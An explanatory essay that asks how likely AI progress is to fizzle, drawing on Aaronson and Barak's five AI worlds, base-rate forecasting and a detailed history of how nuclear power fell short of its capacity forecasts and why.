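# How likely is AI progress to fizzle? Base rates, forecasts and the comparison with nuclear power

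## What would it mean for AI to fizzle?

An AI fizzle is a possible future in which artificial intelligence (AI) matters far less than people expected. AI systems have improved fast over the past decade, and spending has followed. Capital expenditure by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Other technologies have gone through a phase like this and then disappointed. People most often compare AI with nuclear power, a comparison that dates back to the text that named the AI fizzle.

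That text is Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak's *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), a blog post by two theoretical computer scientists. In the future that they call AI-Fizzle, AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon. It still has a significant effect on the world, since it takes over or improves some fraction of jobs and raises productivity. Measured against expectations, though, it is a disappointment, much like nuclear power, whose early promise remains mostly unrealised decades later. The other four worlds are these:

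- Futurama: AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, remains a tool in human hands and does mostly good.
- AI-Dystopia: the technical progress is similar, but surveillance, job losses and concentrated wealth make the change one for the worse.
- Singularia: AIs improve themselves without human data or resources and treat people as benevolent gods would.
- Paperclipalypse: AIs of that same power are hostile or indifferent to people, and humanity dies out.

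Aaronson and Barak assign no probabilities to their five worlds, though forecasters have since done so. The format comes from the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that differ in how hard certain computational problems are. Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures, so we have always lived in one of them without knowing which. The AI worlds depend partly on law, politics and what people happen to discover, and Aaronson and Barak allow that they could mix or that one could change into another.

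They give two ways AI could fizzle, one of which is political. They write that many would argue nuclear power fell short mostly for sociopolitical reasons, and they ask whether AI could also fall short "by political fiat", but leave the question open.

AI progress could also fizzle because of cost. Developers have improved AI largely by training bigger models on more data with more computation, and each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about a hundred times as much computation as the one before, as Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper. If better performance and reliability keep requiring increases of that size, AI may become too expensive for many jobs. A system that handles insurance claims for a tenth of a clerk's wage saves the insurer money if one error in a hundred is acceptable, but if the insurer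 can accept only one in ten thousand, the extra computation could cost more than the clerk. Aaronson and Barak compare this outcome to nuclear fusion, in that an AI worth dramatically more than the resources it consumes might always remain a couple of decades away.

The cause of a fizzle matters more for policy than Aaronson and Barak acknowledge. They write that regulation is not terribly important in a fizzle. That is reasonable if costs cause the fizzle, but if politics does, regulation may be what decided the outcome.

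### Two definitions

The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, defines AI-Fizzle more strictly. Its definition covers futures in which nobody ever creates transformative AI and AI's overall effect on civilisation stays smaller than that of the industrial or the computer revolution. The entry credits the term to Aaronson and Barak, but it compares AI with those two revolutions, where they compared it with current expectations. It also requires that transformative AI never arrive, where they wrote only of "decades later".

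The same future can count as a fizzle under one definition but not the other. In a scenario that the Government Office for Science calls Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028. By 2030 people use AI widely but often give it limited access and autonomy, and it adds very little to economic growth. The office considers several possibilities for later years, including a breakthrough to new kinds of model with far larger effects. If that breakthrough came in 2065, AI would have disappointed for more than thirty years, which is a fizzle on Aaronson and Barak's description. It would not be a fizzle on LessWrong's definition, because transformative AI did arrive. Aaronson and Barak's description would already apply in 2050, when it would still be too early to judge by LessWrong's definition.

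"Transformative" also has several meanings. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* lists some ranging from modest reorganisations of industry, including effects that AI already has, to a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under the weakest meaning, AI is already transformative, so a fizzle in LessWrong's sense is impossible.

Measuring AI against expectations is more useful for a comparison with nuclear power, provided the definition specifies a length of time. By that definition, AI fizzles if, for decades, its effect on the world stays far below what people expected, whatever the cause.

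### Stalls, winters, bubbles and pauses

This definition specifies an outcome but not how it comes about. Several events that people loosely call "AI failing" could lead to a fizzle, but each could also happen without one.

A capability stall is a period of years in which the best AI systems stop improving or improve much more slowly than before. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to the history of passenger aircraft. Airliner speeds rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases steeply near the sound barrier, but air travel kept growing. Similarly, in their scenario of stalled AI progress, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, but businesses keep adopting them and building applications on them.

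Two of the British scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, illustrate how AI could still have a large effect if technical progress slows. Both get the lowest score for capability, 1 out of 5, though even that score assumes systems substantially better than today's. In Slow Burn, adoption also scores 1, and AI causes less disruption than expected. In Open Frontier, adoption scores about 3, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and AI displaces a considerable amount of labour. These scenarios are invented, so they are not evidence about what will happen.

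In a deployment stall, the technology works but stops spreading well before it is as widely used as expected. Nuclear power is the standard example. Reactors generate electricity reliably, but countries built far fewer of them than planners had forecast.

A deployment stall differs from a slow rollout, in which capabilities keep rising while use and economic effect lag behind by years or decades. Electric power, for example, spread slowly through American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but electric motors did not supply more than half of the factories' mechanical power until around 1920, after owners had rebuilt plants to suit them. An observer in 1900 could easily have mistaken the delay for a deployment stall.

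An AI winter is a sharp fall in funding for AI and interest in it. Britain had one after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review of the field for the Science Research Council in 1973. Public support for AI research shrank, then returned in the 1980s.

A stock-market crash on its own is weak evidence of a fizzle, because share prices can collapse while use of the technology grows. In a bubble, investors bid shares up beyond anything that later earnings can justify, and the shares then collapse. The Nasdaq index lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, but use of the internet grew throughout. In Open Frontier, a scenario from the Government Office for Science, businesses turn to cheaper open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), the valuations of the leading developers fall in 2028, and a wider market correction follows.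 AI is spreading at the time, and the developers suffer because of the low price of good models.

In a deliberate pause, people temporarily stop work they could continue. In 1974 a group of leading American biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and work resumed under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar in California the next year. Such a pause delays a technology by months or years. It would become Aaronson and Barak's political route only if the restrictions stayed in place and kept AI out of most of its expected uses.

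### When has a prediction failed?

The claim that predicted gains "failed to arrive" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what was predicted, by when, and how large a gain would count.

The prediction that computers would transcribe speech as well as people do failed if the deadline was 2010, but succeeded if it was 2020. *Rest in Peas* (2023), a repost of a polemical essay from 2010, said speech recognition had died in 2001, when accuracy "flat-lined" short of human levels and the funding went away. In 2017, Microsoft reported that its system had matched human transcribers, with an error rate of 5.1 percent on recorded conversations. The human error rate used for comparison also changed. Microsoft had first measured it at 5.9 percent and matched that, but other researchers then used several transcribers and a more careful procedure and measured 5.1 percent.

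Thresholds for economic effect are even harder to set. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that trend growth in income per head in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3 percent a year. That record includes the arrival of steam power, electricity, computers and the internet, so a test that counts AI as a success only if it lifts growth above 3 percent would also count electricity as a failure.

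Expectations also change over time. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how forecasts of human-level AI grew shorter in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models. It then describes how scepticism took over later in 2025, and how many experts in early 2026 suddenly predicted an imminent intelligence explosion, meaning a runaway acceleration of AI progress. The same result in 2035 could disappoint people who formed their hopes in one of these periods and please those who formed them in another. A claim that progress fell "below expectations" therefore needs to specify when the expectations were held, as well as when the outcome is measured.

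Two forecasting sites have asked their users which of the five worlds will come about, but they judge the answer a century apart. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) resolves on 1 January 2050. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* resolves in 2150, based on the opinions of the site's moderators. According to its description, 2050 is plausibly too early for a correct answer. A breakthrough in 2065 after decades of disappointment could therefore count as a fizzle on Metaculus and as some other world on Manifold.

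A claim with all three parts fixed is easy to check. In the stall scenario by Hobbs and colleagues, the best systems of mid-2030 complete about half of the software engineering tasks that take a human expert four hours. Their paper draws on information up to October 2025. By February 2026 the measured figure was already 12 hours, according to data from the research organisation METR, cited by the Government Office for Science. The office cautions that this measure covers structured software tasks and does not imply equal autonomy in ordinary work. AI progress could still stall, but from a higher level than the one in the scenario.

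### Base rates and the outside view

Past cases can help answer a question like this one, and forecasters have a few terms for describing how to use them. The example of a building project can explain these terms.

Suppose a town council plans a library, and its architect uses the drawings to estimate a price of £10 million by adding up the cost of each part, such as the foundations and the roof, and a margin for bad weather. This is the inside view, a forecast from the particulars of the case. The outside view starts from the record of similar projects. Suppose 12 of the last 20 libraries in the region cost at least a tenth more than planned. Those 20 libraries are the reference class, the past cases that the forecaster has chosen as comparable. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred, here 12 in 20, or 60 percent.

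A base rate depends on the choice of reference class. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, written for British officials who appraise public projects, recommends adding between 2 and 24 percent to the estimated capital cost of a standard building, and between 4 and 51 percent for a non-standard one. At the top of each range, a council library estimated at £10 million would come to £12.4 million as a standard building and £15.1 million as a non-standard one. Somebody has to judge whether an unusual roof makes the library non-standard, and that can't be read off a table of past overruns. Base rates are shares of cases rather than sizes of overrun, but they also depend on how a case is classified.

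The inside view is still useful alongside the outside view. The government's summary page for the *Green Book supplementary guidance* recommends starting with data from past or similar projects, then adjusting for what is unique about the current one, because appraisers tend to be too optimistic. Homes England, the government's housing agency, names a second cause of overruns, strategic misrepresentation, in which people deliberately understate costs, for instance to win approval. The record of finished projects includes the effects of both, so a forecaster can correct for them without working out how much each contributed.

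The terms "inside view" and "outside view" date from about 1993, when Dan Lovallo and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman came up with them, as Lovallo recalls in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*. Kahneman had learned the lesson from a project of his own, which he describes in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school curriculum and textbook on judgement and decision making for Israel's education ministry. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and felt it was doing well. According to the Drucker Institute's *The Outside Game*, its members expected to need about two years, but the book took eight.

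The reference class for AI is much more disputable than the one for libraries. It could be technologies that experts expected to transform the world, such as nuclear power, or earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI, or inventions that found uses across the whole economy, such as electricity. The number of fizzles in each class also depends on how a fizzle is defined. Hardly any invention has had as large an effect as the computer revolution, so almost every technology in these classes has fizzled by LessWrong's historical yardstick. By the yardstick of expectations, a technology fizzled only if people had expected much more of it, so counting fizzles requires research into what people expected.

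## How far did nuclear power fall short of its forecasts?

Expectations for nuclear power are fairly easy to find because official agencies published forecasts of capacity for specific dates. Capacity is the most power that reactors can supply at one moment, measured here in gigawatts (GW). A large reactor supplies about 1 GW.

*Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, an article by Goodman and Krymm in the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), forecast about 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity worldwide by 2000, with a hypothetical maximum of 5,300 GW. At the end of 2000 the world had 438 nuclear plants with a total capacity of 351 GW, according to the IAEA.

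Forecasts for the United States missed by a similar factor. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that developed civilian nuclear power, forecast 825 to 1,500 GW of nuclear capacity for 2000. Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* compares that range with the 99 GW the country had in May 1994. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences puts actual capacity in 2000 at 98 GW.

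Later forecasts for 2000 were lower. *Nuclear Power Development* (Krymm and Charpentier, 1980) cut the forecast for world capacity to between 1,030 and 1,650 GW. *Nuclear power beyond Chernobyl* (Juhn and Kupitz, 1996) gave the IAEA's forecast as 367 to 375 GW.

| Forecast for 2000 | Year made | Forecast (GW) | Outcome (GW) | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, AEC | 1972 | 825–1,500 | 98 | 8.4–15.3 |
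| US, AEC | 1974 | 850–1,400 | 98 | 8.7–14.3 |
| World, AEC | 1974 | 2,450–3,950 | 351 | 7.0–11.3 |
| World, Goodman and Krymm, reference case | 1975 | 3,600 | 351 | 10.3 |
| World, Goodman and Krymm, maximum | 1975 | 5,300 | 351 | 15.1 |
| World, Krymm and Charpentier | 1980 | 1,030–1,650 | 351 | 2.9–4.7 |
| World, Juhn and Kupitz | 1996 | 367–375 | 351 | 1.05–1.07 |

None of these ranges included the outcome. The 1996 forecast came close because construction had already begun on every reactor due by 2000, so the only uncertainty was about delays.

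Nuclear capacity fell short of the forecasts partly because the world used less electricity than expected. Krymm and Charpentier expected reactors to supply 26 to 35 percent of the world's electricity in 2000, and the actual share was about 16 percent. They therefore overestimated this share by a factor of about two, but capacity by a factor of three to five. Lower electricity use accounts for most of the difference. Reactors also produced more electricity for their capacity than Krymm and Charpentier assumed. They assumed 65 percent of maximum output, while the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power* puts the figure generally above 80 percent since around 2000.

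The table leaves out the best-known prediction about nuclear power because it contains no number. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the AEC, told the National Association of Science Writers in New York that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also hoped that the next generation would see an end to famine and live longer. Taken literally, the phrase means that electricity would be so cheap to produce that measuring each household's use would not be worth the trouble, though customers would still have to pay for the power stations. The idea fitted a belief of the time, described by Gielecki and Hewlett, that fuel would become an almost negligible part of the cost of electricity. Strauss did not say in that passage what kind of reactor he had in mind. Some later writers have argued that he meant fusion, but the American Academy of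 Arts and Sciences takes him to have meant fission, the process that today's reactors use.

### How the forecasts moved

Goodman and Krymm also collected twelve years of forecasts of US nuclear capacity in 1980:

| Year of forecast | 1962 | 1964 | 1966 | 1967 | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity expected in 1980 (GW) | 40 | 75 | 95 | 145 | 150 | 151 | 132 | 102 |

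The United States had 50.8 GW of nuclear capacity at the end of 1978, according to the US Energy Information Administration's table *Nuclear Power Plant Operations, 1957-2011*. Capacity had grown by about 5.6 GW a year since 1973, and at that pace it would have reached about 62 GW by the end of 1980. The 1974 forecast for 1980 was far too high, even though it covered only six years.

The oldest forecast, made in 1962, was too low. US capacity passed 40 GW in 1976, four years earlier than forecast. But capacity reached only about a third of the level forecast in 1970.

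Forecasters in the 1960s had little operating experience to go on. The United States had 0.7 GW of nuclear capacity in 1962 and 7.0 GW in 1970, so a forecast of 150 GW for 1980 meant a more than twentyfold increase in ten years. But the forecasters could see a rush of orders. Gielecki and Hewlett report that American utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973, though the utilities later cancelled many of them.

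### The growth arithmetic

In 1975, Goodman and Krymm forecast a considerable slowdown rather than simply extending a steep curve.

World nuclear capacity was 7.1 GW in 1965, and forecasters expected it to reach 92 GW by the end of 1975. That 13-fold increase is about 3.7 doublings in ten years, or one every 2.7 years. At that pace, capacity would have reached about 56,000 GW in 2000, some thirty times the capacity of all the world's power stations in 1978.

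Their forecast of 3,600 GW required a 39-fold increase in 25 years, or one doubling every 4.7 years. They expected growth to keep slowing, with capacity in their reference case doubling every 3.4 years in the late 1970s but every 7.1 years in the 1990s.

The slowdown came sooner and was much sharper than forecast. World nuclear capacity was 108.9 GW at the start of 1979, less than half of the 255 GW forecast for the end of 1980. From the start of 1979 to the end of 2000, capacity doubled about once every 13 years.

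Annual growth rates make these differences look smaller than they are. Goodman and Krymm expected growth to fall from 29 percent a year to an average of about 16 percent, but it averaged about 5.5 percent between 1979 and 2000. Over 25 years, 92 GW becomes about 3,600 GW if it grows by 15.8 percent a year, and about 350 GW if it grows by 5.5 percent. A forecaster can therefore expect growth to slow by almost half and still overestimate capacity after 25 years by a factor of ten.

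Even the forecast's starting point was probably too high. The forecast, prepared for a symposium in May 1975, put North America's nuclear capacity at 49.8 GW by the end of that year. The United States ended the year with 37.3 GW. At the start of 1979, the United States and Canada together had only 54.4 GW.

Goodman and Krymm listed financing, licensing, public attitudes and government commitment as obstacles, and warned that several of these could not yet be quantified. But the oil price rises of 1973 and 1974 had given nuclear power a large advantage in fuel costs. They estimated that nuclear fuel would cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1.6 cents for oil. A utility could recover the extra cost of building a nuclear plant within three or four years.

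In their maximum case, every constraint specific to nuclear power disappears within ten years and utilities choose plants on cost alone. Their reference case, which they based largely on national plans and expert estimates, is about a third lower, which gives a rough idea of how much weight they placed on the obstacles. The outcome was 93 percent below the maximum. They had identified many of the right problems but greatly underestimated their combined effect.

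### Orders fell long before output stopped growing

The shortfall was visible much earlier in orders for new reactors than in the number of reactors in operation. Krymm and Charpentier counted 52 orders in 1974, 32 in 1975 and only 9 in 1978. In the United States, the last order of that era came in 1978, and by 1994 nobody had completed a reactor ordered after 1973.

Meanwhile, the number of operable American reactors rose from 39 in 1973 to 111 in 1991, because utilities were still finishing plants well over a decade after new orders had all but stopped. EIA's *Nuclear Generating Units, 1953-2003* gives a peak of 112 in 1990.

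The same delay appears in world output. Juhn and Kupitz put the construction time for a nuclear plant at five to eight years, after a lead time of one or two years. Orders collapsed in the second half of the 1970s, but world nuclear generation still doubled between 1980 and 1985, from 692 to 1,402 terawatt-hours, so the industry would have seemed to be booming in 1985 to anyone who looked only at output. Annual growth then slowed to 6.4 percent in the late 1980s and 2.8 percent in the early 1990s.

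While nuclear power was growing, however, a forecaster who treated every order as a future plant would have predicted about twice as many American reactors as entered service. Utilities ordered 259 in all. In 2011, according to EIA's *Nuclear Generating Units*, 104 of these were operable and 28 had shut down. The other 127 had not entered service, mostly because utilities had cancelled them.

Krymm and Charpentier had seen orders fall in the figures up to 1978, but they still expected world capacity to grow at least ninefold by 2000. They blamed the fall on political uncertainty rather than cost, and hoped that oil shortages would lead people to view the risks more rationally.

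### Capacity now and the forecasts for 2050

World nuclear capacity has hardly changed since 2000, growing by about 7 percent in 25 years. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Capacity Trend*, it was 364.5 GW at the end of 2004 and 350.7 GW at the end of 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident in Japan. It was 377 GW at the end of both 2024 and 2025.

Total electricity generation grew much faster than nuclear generation, so nuclear power's share fell to 8.4 percent by 2025 (Hunt 2026, *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*). Juhn and Kupitz give the same figure for 1980.

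During this plateau, some forecasts were accurate and others were too low. Juhn and Kupitz's low case for 2015, based on assumptions they described as rather pessimistic, was about 370 GW, and their high case was about 515 GW. The actual figure was 360.5 GW. In 2000 the International Energy Agency, a separate body from the IAEA, forecast 323 GW for 2020, which was 22 percent too low according to the World Nuclear Association. The Uranium Institute, an industry body, published a forecast the same year that was within 1 percent of the outcome. The huge overestimates date from the years of rapid growth and shortly afterwards.

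Expectations are rising again. In 2020 the IAEA projected 363 to 715 GW of nuclear capacity in 2050, as reported in World Nuclear News' *IAEA forecasts doubling of nuclear capacity by 2050 in 'high case'*. The agency has raised its projections every year since. Its 2025 edition gave 561 to 992 GW, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections*, and the 2026 edition gives 641 to 1,045 GW. For 2060, which the agency covers for the first time, the range is 696 to 1,284 GW.

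These ranges are more cautious than those of the 1970s. To reach 1,045 GW by 2050, capacity would have to double about every 17 years, which is slower than it grew between 1979 and 2000. But the fleet is now much larger, so the same percentage growth requires far more construction. The high case in the 2025 edition needs an average of 26 GW of new capacity a year, while the world added 5.9 GW a year over the previous five years.

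The low case would also require a large increase in construction, even though it assumes that current trends continue with few policy changes. In the 2026 edition, it includes 521 GW of new capacity by 2060, some of it to replace reactors that close. That is about 15 GW a year, two and a half times the recent rate.

Both cases also rely on small modular reactors, which the IAEA defines as reactors of up to 300 megawatts (0.3 GW). These make up 23 percent of new capacity in the low case and 28 percent in the high case. That would require roughly 400 to 1,100 reactors, depending on the case and the reactors' average size, and only the first few are operating or under construction.

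## Why did nuclear power stall?

American utilities cancelled 100 reactors between 1972 and the end of 1982, about 45 percent of the nuclear capacity they had ordered. For the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), researchers asked the utilities why, or took the reasons from regulators' written decisions. Many cancellations had more than one reason:

| Reason given | Reactors |
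|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | about half |
| Difficulty raising capital | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37 |
| Other power sources became cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused permission | 6 |

These answers may be biased, because utilities had a motive to blame events outside their control. A utility could charge its customers for an abandoned reactor only if regulators judged the spending prudent.

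### Slower growth in demand

Demand for electricity in the United States grew by 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972, but by only 2.6 percent a year from 1973 to 1982. These figures come from *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. Many reactors took about ten years to build. Over that time, a utility that expected demand to grow by 7.1 percent a year had to double its supply, while one that expected 2.6 percent needed only 29 percent more.

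Most utilities in the early 1970s had forecast demand by extending the past trend, without considering electricity prices or economic growth. Forecasters had expected expensive oil to help nuclear power, but the oil shocks also slowed the growth in electricity use. Plants ordered during the boom kept entering service, and the reserve margin, which is spare capacity as a percentage of peak demand, rose from about 21 percent in 1973 to a peak of about 37 percent. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 percent, according to a 2011 post by Koomey and Nathan Hultman, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...*

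The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, had no difficulty raising capital, but the Energy Information Administration found that it could not justify finishing at least four reactors because lower demand forecasts had pushed the need for them so far into the future. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors, also lists slower demand growth first among five causes.

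But slower demand growth doesn't explain why nuclear power suffered more than coal. Utilities cancelled more than twice as many nuclear units as coal units between 1972 and 1983. In 1982 they still planned to complete about 43 GW of coal capacity between 1988 and 1991, compared with 11 GW of nuclear. Demand also depended partly on price. Electricity prices rose by about 4 percent a year above inflation between 1970 and 1982, after falling for twenty years, so expensive new power stations may have contributed to the slowdown in demand growth.

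### Rising construction costs

A typical American reactor completed in 1971 cost $430 per kilowatt of capacity, and one completed in 1978 cost $1,020, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Both figures are in 1982 dollars, so general inflation does not explain the increase. They are also overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction.

Engineers usually expect costs to fall as an industry gains experience. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. In the standard model, unit cost is proportional to x^(−b), where x is cumulative production, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). If costs rise with production, b and the learning rate are both negative, which is called negative learning.

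Suppose that a country has built 1 GW of reactors and that they cost $1,000 per kilowatt. The cost of later reactors then depends on the learning rate as follows:

| Capacity built so far | Learning rate 20% | Learning rate −20% | Learning rate −115% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 GW | $800 | $1,200 | $2,150 |
| 4 GW | $640 | $1,440 | $4,620 |
| 8 GW | $512 | $1,728 | $9,940 |

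The last column uses the learning rate that *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) estimated from the overnight costs of 107 American plants. Industry guidelines for new reactor designs assume that costs fall by about 6 percent with each doubling, once 8 GW of a design is in place.

An average across the whole industry could hide falling costs for individual designs if utilities kept switching to more expensive ones. Eash-Gates and his colleagues therefore looked separately at the four standard designs with more than 8 GW of American capacity. Costs rose for all four. The first plant built was the cheapest of its design in three cases and among the cheapest in the fourth. However, plants of the same design differed from one another, which may have contributed to the increase.

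The negative learning rate combines the effects of experience, tighter safety rules and more complex reactors, so it does not show that experience made builders worse at their jobs. Individual companies do seem to have learned. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff studied American plants under construction in the early 1980s. His preliminary results, reported in the Office of Technology Assessment chapter, showed that a plant's estimated cost was 8 to 10 percent lower for each site where the same utility had previously built. These savings were too small to offset the general rise in costs.

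Eash-Gates and colleagues also broke down the cost of a plant with a standard Westinghouse reactor into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, the reactor model stayed the same but the plant's cost rose, and indirect costs caused 72 percent of the increase. These are mostly "soft" costs such as engineering design, purchasing, scheduling and supervising workers on site, though they also include temporary buildings.

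Work on site also became much slower. Workers installed 40 percent less steel and 50 percent less concrete per hour in 1987 than in 1976. Productivity fell across American construction, but five to six times faster at nuclear sites. In interviews, craft workers at nuclear plants said they were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because they were waiting for materials or tools, working in overcrowded areas or clashing with other crews' schedules.

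### Regulation

Regulation may have caused many of those soft costs. The number of federal guides to acceptable reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to figures from Komanoff quoted in *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The guides covered risks such as earthquakes, fires and burst pipes, some of which early designers had overlooked or underestimated.

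Regulators often applied new requirements to plants that were already under construction. If a pipe has to run through a steel beam, an engineer can easily allow for it on a drawing. Once the beam is in place, workers may have to cut it or reroute the pipe, and other crews may have to stop while engineers redesign the work and inspectors check it. Nuclear sites employed up to 5,000 workers, so such interruptions were expensive. Builders of the Diablo Canyon plant in California made thousands of small changes to stop components from touching, and each one needed an engineer's evaluation, a new drawing and formal approval.

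Estimates of how much regulation raised costs vary widely. A 1980 study cited by IFP attributed a 176 percent increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed about 30 percent of a cost increase to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site. Their figure comes from a model of the direct cost of the containment building between 1976 and 2017, although IFP presents it as a minimum for whole plants between 1976 and 1988. The containment building accounted for only 3 to 4 percent of plant costs in 1976 and 1987, and the model starts after many of the new rules were already in place. The 30 percent figure therefore doesn't contradict the much larger estimate for earlier years, and it doesn't measure how much regulation added to the cost of a complete plant.

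Other evidence suggests that regulation was not the only cause. In the study of craft workers, each worker lost 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools and 8 hours to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, compared with 5.75 hours to redoing work. Rule changes probably caused some of the waiting as well as the rework, but poor management surely caused some of it too. Costs also varied widely between plants under the same federal regulator. The Office of Technology Assessment compared two plants that were recently finished or nearing completion at the time. Shoreham, on Long Island, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt, while McGuire, in North Carolina, cost $840.

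Utilities cited regulation as a contributing cause for 37 cancellations but as the sole cause for none. The Energy Information Administration concluded that regulation could lead to cancellation by raising costs and lengthening construction, but was not a sufficient reason by itself.

### Three Mile Island and public opposition

Orders for new American reactors had already nearly stopped by March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. Many people date the decline of American nuclear power from this accident, but Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it. The accident can therefore account for at most the other 60 percent, and slow demand and high costs would have caused some of those anyway.

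It did affect reactors that were under construction. Regulators stopped issuing operating licences for ten months and required emergency evacuation plans. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (2026) reports that reactors under construction at the time had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

This comparison overstates the effect of the accident. Costs were already rising, so later plants would have been more expensive without it. Plants that were already late were also more likely to be unfinished in 1979, so delayed plants were overrepresented among those the accident affected. IFP cites an estimate that the safety changes required after the accident added 10 percent to the labour cost and 15 percent to the material cost of a new plant. Rework could make the effect on a half-built plant much larger, but this varied. Florida's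 St. Lucie 2, finished after the accident, took just six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, which was fairly competitive.

Public opposition also began before 1979. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plant sites until certain conditions were met, including a solution for nuclear waste. But states refused permission for only six of the 100 cancelled reactors, and they cited lack of demand among their reasons. Opposition may have had a larger indirect effect, through stricter rules and greater risk for investors. Eric Van Loon of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, said in Time's *Four years after the big scare, nuclear power remains troubled* that the 1979 accident showed a $2 billion investment "could disintegrate in 30 seconds".

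Nobody can know whether orders would have recovered without the accident, but utilities had little reason to order more reactors soon. According to Koomey, reserve margins stayed between 30 and 41 percent from 1975 to 1984, so utilities had more power stations than they needed.

### High interest rates

A nuclear plant earns nothing until it is finished, and most of the cost of its electricity comes from building it. This makes nuclear power unusually sensitive to interest rates. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that interest made up about 35 percent of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 percent for those begun in the mid-1970s. At those rates, a plant that cost $1 billion before interest would have cost about $1.5 billion in total in the first period and $2.9 billion in the second.

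Much of this increase was inflation, however. The Office of Technology Assessment published calculations for a plant built with 7 percent inflation and a 12 percent interest rate. If construction takes twelve years instead of eight, the total cost rises by 45 percent before adjusting for inflation, but by only 10 percent after.

Utilities still had to raise the cash, and they relied increasingly on outside investors, who provided 30 percent of their capital in the early 1960s and more than half by the early 1980s. At the low point in 1981, utility shares sold on average for 70 percent of book value (assets minus debts). Selling new shares at that price to pay for a reactor reduced the value of existing shares, so managers had a good reason to cut construction.

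High interest rates can explain some of the later cancellations, but not the collapse in orders in the mid-1970s. Rates peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981, after orders had stopped.

### Cheaper rivals

Nuclear power's main competitor in the 1970s was coal, which also became more expensive. From 1971 to the 1980s, the cost of building a coal plant roughly tripled after inflation, while the cost of a nuclear plant rose more than fivefold. The average coal plant took about 60 months to build, hardly longer than before, but reactors with construction permits from 1971 to 1974 took about 120 months. A utility unsure about future demand could therefore wait much longer before committing to a coal plant than to a reactor.

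Nuclear plants completed by the early or mid-1970s produced cheaper electricity than coal. By 1982, the Energy Information Administration expected new reactors to have a significant cost advantage over coal in only two regions, New England and the South Atlantic. Coal became more competitive mostly because nuclear costs rose faster than coal costs, so competition from coal is hard to count as a separate cause of the stall.

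A 1978 law opened part of the electricity market to a newer kind of rival, independent power producers, whose output grew from 71 terawatt-hours in 1979 to almost 400 in 1995. Private investors in a competitive market bear the risk of cost overruns, which regulated utilities could often pass on to their customers. This competition helps explain why reactor orders did not return in the 1980s and 1990s, but it came too late to have caused the original collapse.

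### Do nuclear costs always rise?

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, which may be unusual. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those built worldwide. Earlier research had concentrated on the United States and France. The Breakthrough Institute's summary of their results, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, reports that costs rose much more slowly in many other countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea. Lovering and her co-authors concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the institute, a think tank that wants to make nuclear power cheap.

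Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, rejected both the method and the conclusion. Their main objection was that overnight cost leaves out interest. A reactor that takes twelve years to build can have the same overnight cost as one that takes six, but the slower one costs its owner more in interest. Overnight cost therefore understates the increase in countries where construction slowed down.

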